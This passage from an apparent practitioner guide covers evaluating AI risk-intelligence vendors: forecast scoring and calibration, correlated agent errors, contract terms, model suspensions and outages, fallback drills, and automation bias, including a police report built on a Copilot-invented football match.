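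Perhaps "unescorted" meant using the normal channel without Iran's approval. Vanguard reported that by late March Iran was vetting ships and sending them along a corridor close to its coast, and that Lloyd's List had tracked none outside it since 15 March. If so, the two-week forecast was probably right. But Windward's *Iran War Maritime Intelligence Daily* (2026) reports that three Omani-controlled ships left by the normal channel on 2 April, so the four-week forecast was still badly wrong. The monitor never marked the question as resolved. In July it put the chance of a first unescorted transit within a week at 1%, although its own log listed ships passing in April and May.

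| Forecast | Probability | Everyday reading | Score | Monitor's apparent reading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unescorted transit within two weeks | 1% | Happened | 0.98 | Didn't happen | 0.0001 |
| Unescorted transit within four weeks | 3% | Happened | 0.94 | Didn't happen | 0.0009 |
| US strikes cease within a month | 9% | Happened | 0.83 | Didn't happen | 0.008 |
| Average | | | 0.92 | | 0.003 |

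The same three forecasts are almost as bad as possible or almost perfect, depending on what a few words mean. The 0.83 seems fair, since most readers would take a halt of several weeks as strikes "ceasing". A careful scorer would probably exclude the Hormuz forecasts, because nobody can forecast a first transit that has already happened, but excluding them wouldn't have helped a shipper who read "1%" in March and concluded that nothing could get through.

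Even the 0.83 score proves little about the monitor, because events with a 9% chance should happen about one time in eleven. The outcomes were also linked, since Trump made the ceasefire conditional on Iran reopening the strait. A tool that updates three times a day produces hundreds of probabilities, but most of them concern the same few events. A buyer needs roughly 90 separate forecasts of 10% to have a good chance of noticing that such events really happen 20% of the time.

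The Endowment was fairly open about these limits. In a note on the monitor's timelines, it warns that they show agreement among the agents, "not calibrated probabilities" (St. Gallen Endowment). It adds that assessments from before 13 March were backfilled. Backfilled entries can't count as forecasts because they were added after their dates. The IMD article left out both warnings. It also described the regional war figure as climbing steadily since the fifth day, a trend that may rest largely on backfilled entries. Still, outsiders can find these faults only because the Endowment published its questions, dates and numbers.

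### Fourteen agents on one model

The IMD article argues that testing a view against "fourteen independently reasoned frameworks" gives a more rigorous basis for decisions than agreeing with one expert. Keeping the agents apart prevents a common fault of human teams, in which everyone drifts towards the senior analyst's opinion. But all fourteen agents can still make the same mistake, because they run on the same model and read the same reports. If a report is missing from the shared evidence, none of them has it. The briefing of 30 June, for example, acknowledged that an Iranian attack on US bases in Kuwait and Bahrain had gone undetected for two cycles.

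A standard formula shows how much shared error matters. Suppose each agent's error has variance s², and any two agents' errors have correlation r. The average of n agents then has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Independent agents would bring it down to s²/n. The number of independent agents that would do as well as the real ones is therefore:

effective number of agents = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 14 agents and r = 0.6, this is 14 ÷ 8.8, or about 1.6. The 0.6 is an illustration, not a measurement of this monitor. If r were 0.2, the 14 agents would count as about 3.9. Adding more agents of the same kind hardly helps, since at r = 0.6 even 100 agents count as about 1.7.

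Visible disagreement doesn't show that r is low. In one table of the monitor's estimates, the red team gave an event a 10% chance in the shortest period and the tail-risk agent gave it 64%. Estimates can differ that much and still all be too high or all too low. Measuring r requires questions with known outcomes, to check whether the agents tend to be wrong together.

The red team's vote also has little effect on the result. If thirteen agents vote to raise a scenario by two points and the red team votes to lower it by two, the average still rises by 1.7 points. The red team's written argument is probably more useful to a reader than its vote.

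The Endowment tested the framework on other models. The ranking of scenarios stayed broadly the same, but a version that reasoned from Tehran's perspective and used non-Western sources swapped the top two. The Endowment concludes that the design matters more than the model. The result could equally suggest that the choice of sources and viewpoint matters a great deal, since the top scenario is the one most readers will remember.

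These questions now affect paying customers, or soon may. In May the Endowment offered a private pilot to hedge funds, commodity firms and other institutions, which could submit their own scenario and receive a probability, an uncertainty interval and a signed audit record (St. Gallen Endowment's *Iran Monitor* (2026)). The signature helps show that nobody has altered the forecast, which is useful for scoring it later, but it doesn't show whether the forecast is accurate. A buyer should ask how the Endowment calculated the interval. If the calculation treats the agents as independent and r is really 0.6, the interval should be about three times as wide.

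Using models from several suppliers may reduce the shared error, though those models learn from much of the same text. Giving some agents different sources, or having a person write down a probability before looking at the tool's, should help more.

### AI against skilled forecasters

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, offers a broader comparison, with questions on armed conflict, economics, markets and other subjects. In October 2025 the institute reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The superforecasters had answered an earlier set of questions, so the institute adjusted the scores for difficulty. It projected that models would match them in about November 2026, with a wide margin of uncertainty.

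Models have improved a lot since then, and the best may now match or beat superforecasters on such questions. So a buyer has no good reason to dismiss a forecast just because a model made it. But benchmark questions have precise wording and clear outcomes, which the Hormuz question lacked, and a strong average over many subjects is weak evidence of accuracy on a narrow one, such as railways in Peru.

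The copper buyer can run its own comparison. Each quarter it writes 30 questions about the countries that matter to it and records the tool's answer, an analyst's answer and the historical frequency of each event. It needs the historical frequency because anyone can score well on rare events. If coups happen in 2% of country-years, a forecaster who says "2%" every time gets a Brier score of about 0.02, close to a perfect 0, without knowing anything about any country.

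### What to ask the vendor for

The buyer first asks the vendor for a dated archive of every forecast, including those that proved badly wrong, with the model version recorded and no entries added later. If the vendor has no such archive, the buyer can save the dashboard's numbers every Monday, though collecting enough of them will take a year or more.

Each forecast also needs a resolution rule, which states before the event what will count as a yes. For the railway, it could read "no freight train runs between the mine and the port for 48 consecutive hours between 1 and 31 May, according to the operator's notices". The rule should name someone who doesn't work on the tool to decide unclear cases. The equivalent for a country score is a written statement of what the score predicts and over what period, and for a map it is the denominator.

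Finally, the buyer needs to see the tool's calibration, which means how often events happened when the tool gave them a particular probability. A tool can be well calibrated overall and still be poorly calibrated on the forecasts that matter. These invented figures show all the forecasts of about 20% that a tool made in two years.

| Region | Forecasts of about 20% | Events that happened | Share |
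|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 250 | 25 | 10% |
| Latin America | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Africa | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| All | 400 | 80 | 20% |

Across all regions, events happened as often as the tool predicted. In Latin America, they happened twice as often, and with 100 forecasts that gap is very unlikely to be chance. Thin local coverage could be the cause, because a tool that misses the first reports of unrest will keep its probabilities too low. Until the vendor fixes the problem, the copper buyer should treat a "20%" for Peru as closer to 40%, and any leader who sees the number needs to know that too.

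## Choosing a vendor, writing the contract and being able to leave

Most of the checks in the earlier sections depend on things only the vendor can supply, such as discarded items, old forecasts and advance notice of a new model. A buyer's best chance to negotiate for these is before it signs the contract. Once its analysts rely on the tool, the vendor has little reason to offer more, and leaving becomes expensive.

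### The firms behind the screen

The copper buyer signs one contract, but its brief depends on several firms, most of which it has probably never spoken to.

| Link | What it supplies | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Data licensors | News, event records, analysts' reports | Which titles the vendor may show or store |
| Vendor | Source list, filters, prompts, dashboard | Cut-offs, prompts, choice of model |
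| Model supplier | The language model | Versions, content filters, how long it keeps queries |
| Cloud host | Computers and storage | Its own software, sometimes with outages as a result |
| The customer's own AI assistant | Answers written from the vendor's data | What it picks out, adds or leaves out |

The last link, Silobreaker's connection for customers' own AI assistants, dates from April 2026 and works with ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI assistants to outside data. In its datasheet, Silobreaker suggests having the assistant scan the customer's intelligence requirements, identify "material changes" and write a short brief for leaders.

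The vendor's safeguards mostly stop at that connection. Suppose the platform returns 40 items about Peru and the assistant puts five in the brief. Silobreaker may have checked the sources of all 40, but it didn't choose the five, and it doesn't control what the assistant remembers about the reader or whether the assistant adds something from the open web. The brief still links to Silobreaker, so the vendor appears to endorse it. An assistant can also create the report inside the platform, which should leave a better record than an answer in a chat window.

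Turning on such a connection adds a selection point, which needs an owner and an entry in the register. It makes sense to give the connection to analysts but not executives until someone has tested the assistant.

### Due diligence in order

The cheap checks come first, because any of them can rule out a vendor before the buyer spends a month on a trial.

The buyer starts by writing down its requirements and the mines, ports, roads and suppliers they concern. Otherwise the vendor will choose what to demonstrate, and vendors tend to pick wars that every tool covers well. *Geopolitical Risk Intelligence*, a guide for practitioners from the vendor Seerist, also recommends starting from the company's exposure and testing a platform on a real requirement, which is good advice for judging any vendor.

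Next, the buyer asks each vendor to fill in the table above with names, model versions and countries. It should also ask whether the tool calls a fixed version of a model or whichever is newest. If a vendor can't say which model ranks the news, it can't promise to warn the buyer when that model changes.

Coverage is quick to check too. The copper buyer can ask how many items the tool collected last month from outlets in southern Peru, and in which languages. A vendor that replies only "We cover 195 countries" hasn't answered the question. This is also the stage to ask about security, most importantly how fast the vendor patches known flaws and whether it stores each customer's searches separately.

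Vendors' figures on quality are hard to compare because the metrics behind their real-time features "remain fragmented", according to Murphy and Johnson in *Market Insight*, a summary of their market study for the research firm Verdantix. They add that noise becomes an obstacle as the leading vendors grow. So the buyer has to produce its own figures.

References come last because the vendor picks them. A former customer who left will usually tell the buyer more.

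### What would support the vendors' claims

Babel Street, which sells software for investigations, launched an agentic product called Insights Investigator in 2026. An analyst states an objective and reviews a plan, which AI agents then carry out. The launch text, in Help Net Security's *Babel Street targets AI-driven threats with new agentic investigation capabilities*, promises audit trails, "rights-cleared" data, Challenge Agents that help test the output, and "human-controlled gates", presumably points where the work waits for a person's approval. Early users reportedly cut their research time by more than half, but that figure doesn't show whether they missed more or less than before.

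In *Everyone Has AI. Not Everyone Has Credible Data*, Seerist's chief executive, Berry (2026), describes more than 15 years of selecting and verifying sources. Berry also says that general chatbots fill gaps with fiction, but that Seerist's system can't do this, "by design".

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Silobreaker: "clear evidence and traceability" | An outsider traces 20 statements from reports the buyer ordered, some of them written by the buyer's own assistant | Links that open |
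| Babel Street: human-controlled gates | Logs of how often analysts changed or stopped a plan | A picture of the approval button |
| Babel Street: Challenge Agents | The share of planted errors they catch, and of sound statements they wrongly dispute | Examples the vendor chose |
| Babel Street: rights-cleared data | A warranty, with a promise to cover the buyer's costs if a publisher objects | The phrase in a brochure |
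| Seerist: vetted sources | The source list, with the date and result of each review | Years in business |
| Seerist: no invented answers | Results on many questions that its collection can't answer | One refusal in a demonstration |

The Challenge Agents are easy to test. The buyer takes 40 short drafts and plants one error in each of 20, such as a claim that a railway has reopened when the source reports only a vote to reopen it. The agents are useful if they flag 16 of the faulty drafts and two of the sound ones, but if they flag 12 of the sound ones as well as the 16 faulty ones, analysts will soon ignore them. The buyer should also ask whether the Challenge Agents run on the same model as the agents they check.

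The claim that a language model can't make up answers is a strong one, since the models Solopova and colleagues tested gave flawed answers even when given the right passages. The buyer can write 50 questions that can't be answered from the collection, some containing an invented detail, and count the made-up replies. Even if there are none, the true rate on such questions could be as high as about 7%.

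### A trial on the buyer's own past events

A buyer can also run the replay test for missed events before a purchase. The buyer searches the vendor's archive itself, without showing the vendor its list of twenty past events. It should count only what customers could see at the time, because the vendor may have filled gaps in the archive afterwards.

Suppose vendor A showed 15 of the events and vendor B showed 11. Ten appear in both archives, five only in A's, one only in B's and four in neither. Only the six events on which the vendors differ help show which is better. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that A is better.

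Twenty events are therefore too few to rank similar vendors, but enough to identify a very bad one. The buyer can also ask each vendor which step dropped the Juliaca march. A vendor that finds the answer within a few days has shown that its logs work. One that only says it is improving its coverage of Peru probably doesn't know.

The buyer should then use both tools live for a month, with the same requirements entered in each, while analysts record late alerts, false alarms and wasted time. Vendors often assign their best staff to a trial, and those staff may adjust the filters by hand. The contract should therefore name the trial settings as the starting point, so that the buyer gets the tool it tested.

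### Contract terms and the likely resistance

| Term | Why the buyer needs it | Likely resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes to models, prompts and cut-offs, with time to retest | A new version may drop reports that the old one kept | Strong, because vendors update often and treat prompts as trade secrets |
| Access to discarded items | Nobody can estimate recall without them | Strong, because of storage, publishers' licences and embarrassment |
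| Logs for an agreed period | They show which step failed | Moderate, because of cost and other customers' privacy |
| Limits on the use of queries | Searches reveal the buyer's plans and worries | Moderate, because vendors use queries to improve the product |
| Names of subcontractors, with notice of new ones | The buyer can check them for legal and security problems | Mild for names, strong for a veto |
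| Notice of errors | A reader may already have acted on a false report | Strong, because a notice admits a fault |
| Exit with data | The buyer can move without starting again | Mild for the buyer's own data, strong for the vendor's scores |

The last column is a judgement from vendors' incentives, since few such contracts are public.

The change clause has to cover any change in which model handles which step, not just a change in the model named in the contract. When Anthropic restored its Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026 after a suspension, it announced that some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, would fall back to the older Opus 4.8, as the risk intelligence firm RANE (2026) reported. A contract that said only "the vendor uses Fable 5" would not have covered a similar change to the tasks that matter to a risk team.

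A fair compromise is for the vendor to give 30 days' notice of planned changes to the tool and same-day notice of forced ones, since it may learn of those only that day. For planned changes, the vendor would also run the old and new versions side by side for two weeks. It can describe which step changed and why without handing over the prompt. If the new version fails the buyer's retest, the buyer should be able to end the contract without a penalty.

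The vendor can keep all discarded items for 30 days and supply their full text where the publisher's licence allows it. Otherwise, it supplies each item's headline, web address and score, and the step that dropped it. The buyer draws the sample of discarded items to review.

A vendor's promises about queries hold only if every firm that handles the queries can meet them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company began requiring 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to get around its safeguards. A vendor that had promised to delete every query immediately could not have kept that promise after moving to the new model. The contract should state the longest time that any firm handling a query will keep it. It should also bar the vendor from publishing search trends, even anonymous ones,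 because if only three companies buy from a mine, they can easily guess who has been searching for it.

The contract should require the vendor to send an error notice within a day, listing the affected briefs. The requirement should cover failures to collect information as well as false reports. Vendors may accept this clause more readily if it says that a notice isn't an admission of liability.

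When the buyer leaves, it takes its requirements, source ratings, edits and provenance records in a format that other software can read, and the vendor then deletes its copies. It's worth testing the export once a year, because an untested export may produce files that other software can't easily use, such as thousands of PDFs.

A small buyer won't get all of these terms. If it can get only three, it should probably choose notice of changes, a sample of discarded items and the right to leave early, because the right to leave early gives the vendor a reason to honour the other two.

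### Rules on outside suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other EU financial firms since January 2025. It covers digital and data services that outside firms supply on an ongoing basis, a category broad enough to include a risk dashboard. The financial firm remains fully responsible for meeting its legal duties. It must list its technology contracts in a register, and each contract must specify where the supplier handles the data, how the firm gets it back and when the firm can terminate.

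When a service supports a "critical or important function", DORA also requires the contract to include rights to inspect and audit, notice of developments that could seriously affect the service, and an exit plan with a transition period. A country score that sets a bank's lending limits might support such a function, though a news dashboard usually won't.

DORA also lets EU authorities oversee the most important technology suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, from November 2025, includes the large cloud hosts but not OpenAI or Anthropic, so a bank can't assume that a supervisor is examining its model supplier.

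In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance on third-party relationships in June 2023. It covers these relationships from planning and due diligence through contract negotiation and monitoring to termination, and recommends more effort for more critical activities. It isn't binding in itself and has no terms specific to language models. A bank should check for later changes before relying on it.

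A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025 directs federal agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor and to stop vendors from training commercial AI on non-public government data without consent. It excludes national security systems, where much intelligence work takes place. Another budget office memorandum, from December 2025, requires contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A presidential memo in June 2026 required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026).

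None of these rules gives the copper buyer any rights. But a vendor with European banks among its customers should already have DORA terms, and the copper buyer can ask for the same ones.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the US defence department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 26 February the company refused to drop these prohibitions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

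The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's response on 27 February and 3 March. President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. On 6 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

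Contractors then had to work out what the ban covered. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers in the California case described a much narrower ban than the one first announced. They told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department. Under the designation at issue in that case, contractors could also use Claude as a general tool to write software for a defence system, though the department could forbid this separately. A contractor that removed Claude everywhere in the first week would have done more than the government later said was necessary.

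The department had relied on two laws. Anthropic challenged each in a different court, and the courts have since disagreed. In August the California judge found that the department had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

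The majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk because of what it does, whatever its motives. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that openly enforcing ordinary licence terms could now count against a contractor. CCIA lobbies for technology companies, but the dissenting judge made much the same point.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

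Constantin reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic and expected to finish that month. So one of the world's best-funded organisations needed roughly six months to change model supplier.

A dispute like this could affect even a copper buyer with no defence business. A vendor that sells to both the Pentagon and private companies may prefer to run one version of its product, in which case it would change the model for everybody. Its private customers might notice only that their briefs had started to read differently.

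### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The Pentagon's offices had up to 180 days to stop using Claude, but users of Fable 5 lost access less than five hours after an export control order. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026. It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's newest models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) had a script calling Fable 5 about once a minute, and it got its first error at 9:59 pm. Access returned on 1 July.

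Anthropic's other models kept working, which limited the damage. In Anthropic's own apps, new sessions moved to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8, while software that called Fable 5 directly got an error, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic pulls Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. In a risk tool, an automatic substitute may select different news without anyone noticing, and an error may leave out news from Peru and lead the reader to think nothing happened there.

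In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised affected companies to find every system that might call the model, including indirectly through a vendor. It also recommended checking what the software falls back to, and recording when access stopped and which model took over. A risk team also needs that record to know which of its June briefs came from an untested substitute.

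A second American supplier might not have been a safe backup, because the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### The November outages

Sometimes services fail without warning. On 11 November, a fault at Microsoft disrupted Outlook, Teams and the Copilot assistant worldwide. On 13 November, a failure in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the US for more than four hours. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and a classified network at the National Security Agency had problems on 17 November.

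*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), found no sign that the outages had a common cause. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a link or of a cyberattack. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI agents weren't responsible. The director of national intelligence attributed the security agency's trouble to patching. Organisations are hurrying to fix flaws that AI tools have found, and the fixes can break things.

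Microsoft's outage matters most for a risk team because it hit the channels that carry the brief. On 11 November, an intelligence tool that was working normally might have been unable to reach a director who reads everything in Outlook. A company that queried Silobreaker through Copilot could have lost its assistant and its email at the same time. Travelling staff also needed to hear quickly that flights were grounded.

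### A fallback plan and a drill

Customers had about six months' notice in one of the three cases, under five hours in another and none in the third. The team should plan for a loss without warning, because that plan would also cover slower losses.

| What fails | How the team notices | What it does that day | If the loss continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Errors, or a notice that another model has taken over | Switches to a substitute it has already tested, and says so in the brief | Retests fully and adjusts the cut-offs |
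| The vendor's platform | The time of the last collection stops advancing | Reads a fixed list of 15 sources and calls local managers | Exports its data and brings in another vendor |
| One source feed | A country's item count drops sharply | Reads those outlets directly | Finds replacements |
| Email and chat | Nobody confirms an alert | Phones the people who need to act | Delivers the brief by phone or on paper |

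The screen should always show when the tool last collected news from each country and which model processed it. Otherwise, the team may take hours to notice a problem.

The substitute model should come from another supplier and, if possible, run on another cloud host. An open-weight model on the company's own machines is a good final backup, since no supplier can switch it off remotely. If its developer is Chinese, the team should first test it on reports about protests in China, because researchers have found that such models can refuse requests on that topic.

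A second supplier helps less if it can fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose each supplier is unavailable on 2% of days. If their failures are independent, both are down on 0.04% of days, or about one day in seven years. If a quarter of each one's failures come from a shared cause, such as a cloud host or a government order, both are down about two days a year.

Twice a year, somebody outside the team should switch off the main model in the morning without telling the analysts, who still have to send a brief by noon. A test copy running on the substitute model receives five past events that the company would not have wanted to miss. The organiser records how long the analysts took to notice, when the brief went out, whether it named the substitute, and how many of the five events the substitute showed. Every second drill also rules out email and chat. The emergency phone list is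 worth printing beforehand, because it may well be in a shared Microsoft folder, which could be unavailable in the same outage.

A team also needs to test the main model before returning to it, because the service may have changed. When Fable 5 came back after 19 days, it had a new rule about which tasks went to an older model.

### One vendor, two vendors or an in-house tool

Buying one tool is the quickest option and often the only realistic one. A vendor spreads the cost of licences, translation and human analysts over many customers. Seerist, for example, advertises 10 to 15 new analyst reports a day, which no copper buyer could match. But the buyer has to accept the vendor's filters and can see only as much of the filtered-out material as the contract allows.

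A company that builds its own tool controls the prompts, the cut-offs and the logs, and can keep every discarded item its licences permit. It still depends on a model supplier and on publishers, so building in-house wouldn't have protected anyone from the June suspension. It also needs people to maintain the tool for years, because many in-house systems stop working well when the engineer who wrote them leaves.

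A third option is to buy the data and build only the software that selects from it. Connections like Silobreaker's have made this easier. If the platform returns 40 items and the company's own software picks five, an analyst can check the other 35. The company still can't see what the platform dropped before returning the 40.

How much a second vendor adds depends on how many of the relevant reports missed by the first it shows. If each tool shows 75% of the relevant reports and their misses are independent, the two together show about 94%. If the second tool shows only a tenth of what the first missed, the two together show 77.5%, so the buyer has paid for a second contract to gain 2.5 percentage points.

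Two vendors that use the same model will tend to share its preference for famous outlets, its refusals and its misreadings. Their sources can still differ, and one may collect reports from the Juliaca radio station when the other doesn't. If two vendors use different models but rely on the same news agencies, neither will show a march that the agencies didn't cover. A buyer that mainly worries about thin local coverage will gain more from a second set of sources than from a second model.

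The trial results can settle the question for a particular pair of vendors. Vendor A showed 15 of the copper buyer's 20 events, and adding vendor B would have raised that to 16. A second full licence is a lot to pay for one more event. The money might be better spent on a Peruvian press-monitoring service, if that service would have found some of the four events both vendors missed.

A company without an intelligence team would probably do best to buy one tool with a good exit clause and call its local managers regularly. A bank or government office that already employs analysts has more reason to buy data and build its own selection system, at least for the few requirements where missing something would do serious harm. Either way, the second source should be as different from the first as the budget allows.

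## Human review before release and what leaders are told

Whichever tool a company buys or builds, someone usually reads the brief before it goes to leaders. Vendors and government agencies both present this reviewer as the main safeguard. A careful reviewer will catch a wrong date or a misread source, but can do much less about a report the tool never showed them.

### What a reviewer can fix

In the earlier example, the copper buyer's tool shows 200 items a day, of which 120 are relevant, and misses another 39 relevant ones. If a flawless reviewer checks all 200 and removes the 80 irrelevant ones, precision rises from 60% to 100%, but recall stays at 75% because the reviewer never sees the 39 missed items. A real reviewer will also reject some relevant items by mistake. If they reject six, 114 of the 159 relevant items remain, and recall falls to 72%.

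Reviewers can notice a gap in the brief only if they have information from outside the tool. Someone who has already heard from the manager in Peru that miners are marching will ask why Juliaca isn't in the brief. On days without such a tip, spending ten minutes on a fixed list of local outlets before opening the tool would give reviewers some chance of noticing what is missing. Sampling the items the tool discarded is a more thorough way to find gaps.

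### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice and to overlook problems the machine doesn't flag. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both effects in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students watched the gauges in a simulated cockpit, and some had a computer aid that announced most of the events they had to respond to. Students with the aid noticed only about 59% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

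The study is old, and its participants were students rather than analysts. But the students could have checked the gauges, while someone who reviews only a shortlist has nothing comparable to check.

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They could change their first answer after seeing advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too readily, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the pattern may differ among professionals. If it does hold for them, a short introductory course could make reviewers more trusting of AI.

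Professional training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a course on AI, six medical cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. That half averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. Medicine is very different from geopolitics, but a doctor checking a model's fluent diagnosis is doing much the same job as an analyst checking its fluent summary.

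No published experiment seems to have tested how working intelligence analysts review a brief that AI selected. The size of the effect on them is unknown, though it would be surprising if they were immune. Reminding reviewers to be careful is unlikely to be enough, so a team should also change how its reviewers work.

### The football match that never happened

On 16 October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, advised Aston Villa football club not to give tickets to supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv for a match on 6 November. Such groups advise on safety at public events and depend heavily on the police for information. After strong public criticism, the group's chair asked West Midlands Police for a written account of the intelligence behind its risk assessment.

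The force's report of 24 October stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham in November 2023, but there was no such match. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter to the home secretary, gives the official inspectorate's preliminary findings. One interviewee told the inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

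A senior commander prepared the report, apparently with approval from leaders at the top of the force, who had the authority to stop it. But the people best placed to check it didn't get the chance. Some of the material hadn't passed through the force's own intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report.

The chair of the parliamentary committee that investigated the case said that a phone call to London's police about the West Ham match would soon have exposed the error (Hansard, *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, 2026). The force was still considering whether to use AI and hadn't authorised it, so there was presumably no procedure for reviewing AI output.

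Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and attributes only one of them, the match, to AI. The report described Maccabi supporters in Amsterdam "throwing innocent members of the public into the river" before an earlier match. Dutch police told the inspectors that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had gone into a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The report also said that 5,000 officers were on duty in Amsterdam. The Dutch commanders said they had deployed 1,200 and understood 5,000 to be the number at a different match in Paris. West Midlands Police couldn't check these claims against the original notes of its conversation with the Dutch police, because the officer who took them had thrown them away.

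AI may have played a larger part than the inspectors first knew. In February 2026, the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cited confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Senior officers had repeated the false information to the safety group and Parliament.

An AI error alone does not explain the ban. The false match appeared in writing eight days after the original decision, although Cooke thinks the report's inaccuracies were already in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation. Cooke also concludes that confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits an existing view, influenced the assessment. This bias was probably worse because officers were writing the report to support a recommendation they had already made.

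The safety group did one thing right by asking for the evidence in writing. The document it received contained more material than the oral briefings, but also more mistakes. Checking every sentence in it would not have shown the group what the police had left out. According to Hansard, the force never passed on intelligence that some people in Birmingham were threatening to "arm themselves" against the visiting fans.

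The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told the parliamentary committee that the force didn't use AI and that the match came from a Google search. He then apologised in a letter, quoted in PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament*, and said he had learned about Copilot only while preparing the force's response to the inspectors. He has since retired. In August, the police conduct watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

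The inspectorate's final report recommends that chief constables put robust quality checks on any intelligence that AI helped to produce, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). It also says members of safety groups should declare their use of AI and have a person verify the output. West Midlands Police has barred AI from similar intelligence work. The ban would keep out another invented match, but it wouldn't have corrected a person's misremembered account of the canal. A company would do better to check every important claim, whether a person or AI wrote it.

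### Fitting review into a working day

If a proper check takes six minutes, checking all 200 items on the copper buyer's dashboard takes 20 hours a day. One analyst who has to approve everything in a seven-hour day gets about two minutes per item, without breaks. The company can truthfully say that a person reviews every item, but at that speed the analyst mostly reads the items without checking them.

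A better plan spends most of the time on the ten items that reach leaders and takes a random sample of 20 from the other 190:

10 × 20 minutes + 20 × 6 minutes = 320 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes

Twenty minutes is enough to trace the report to its origin, compare each important sentence with the original passage, check names and figures, and search for reports that contradict it. In the Birmingham case, the last two checks would probably have been enough. Reading the fifty discarded items suggested in the earlier section on missed reports adds almost half an hour. One person can fit all of this into a day, though not comfortably, and will need a deputy.

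The 20 items checked at random each day show how reliable the unchecked items are. Checking them won't catch every error on the dashboard, because the reviewer has only about an 11% chance of picking any one of the 190 items. Over a month of 20 working days, the reviewer checks 400 items. If none has a serious error, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 0.9%, or fewer than two items a day. If the reviewer finds 20 errors, the dashboard needs a warning and the team has to find out which step is causing them.

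### Where to place the reviewer

Most organisations put human review just before release. That is the right time to check wording, but by then the tool's output has already set the brief's subject. If a model drafted the main judgement, the draft also frames the question, and an editor who improves the sentences may never think of a different question.

An easy remedy is for the reviewer to form a view first. The copper buyer's analyst could skim the headlines of all 200 items and of the local outlets, then write down the five that matter most before seeing the tool's ten. If the railway blockade is on the analyst's list but not the tool's, the analyst has something specific to investigate. The order matters because people can change their minds after seeing a model's reasoning, as the legal expert in the Redgrave comparison did.

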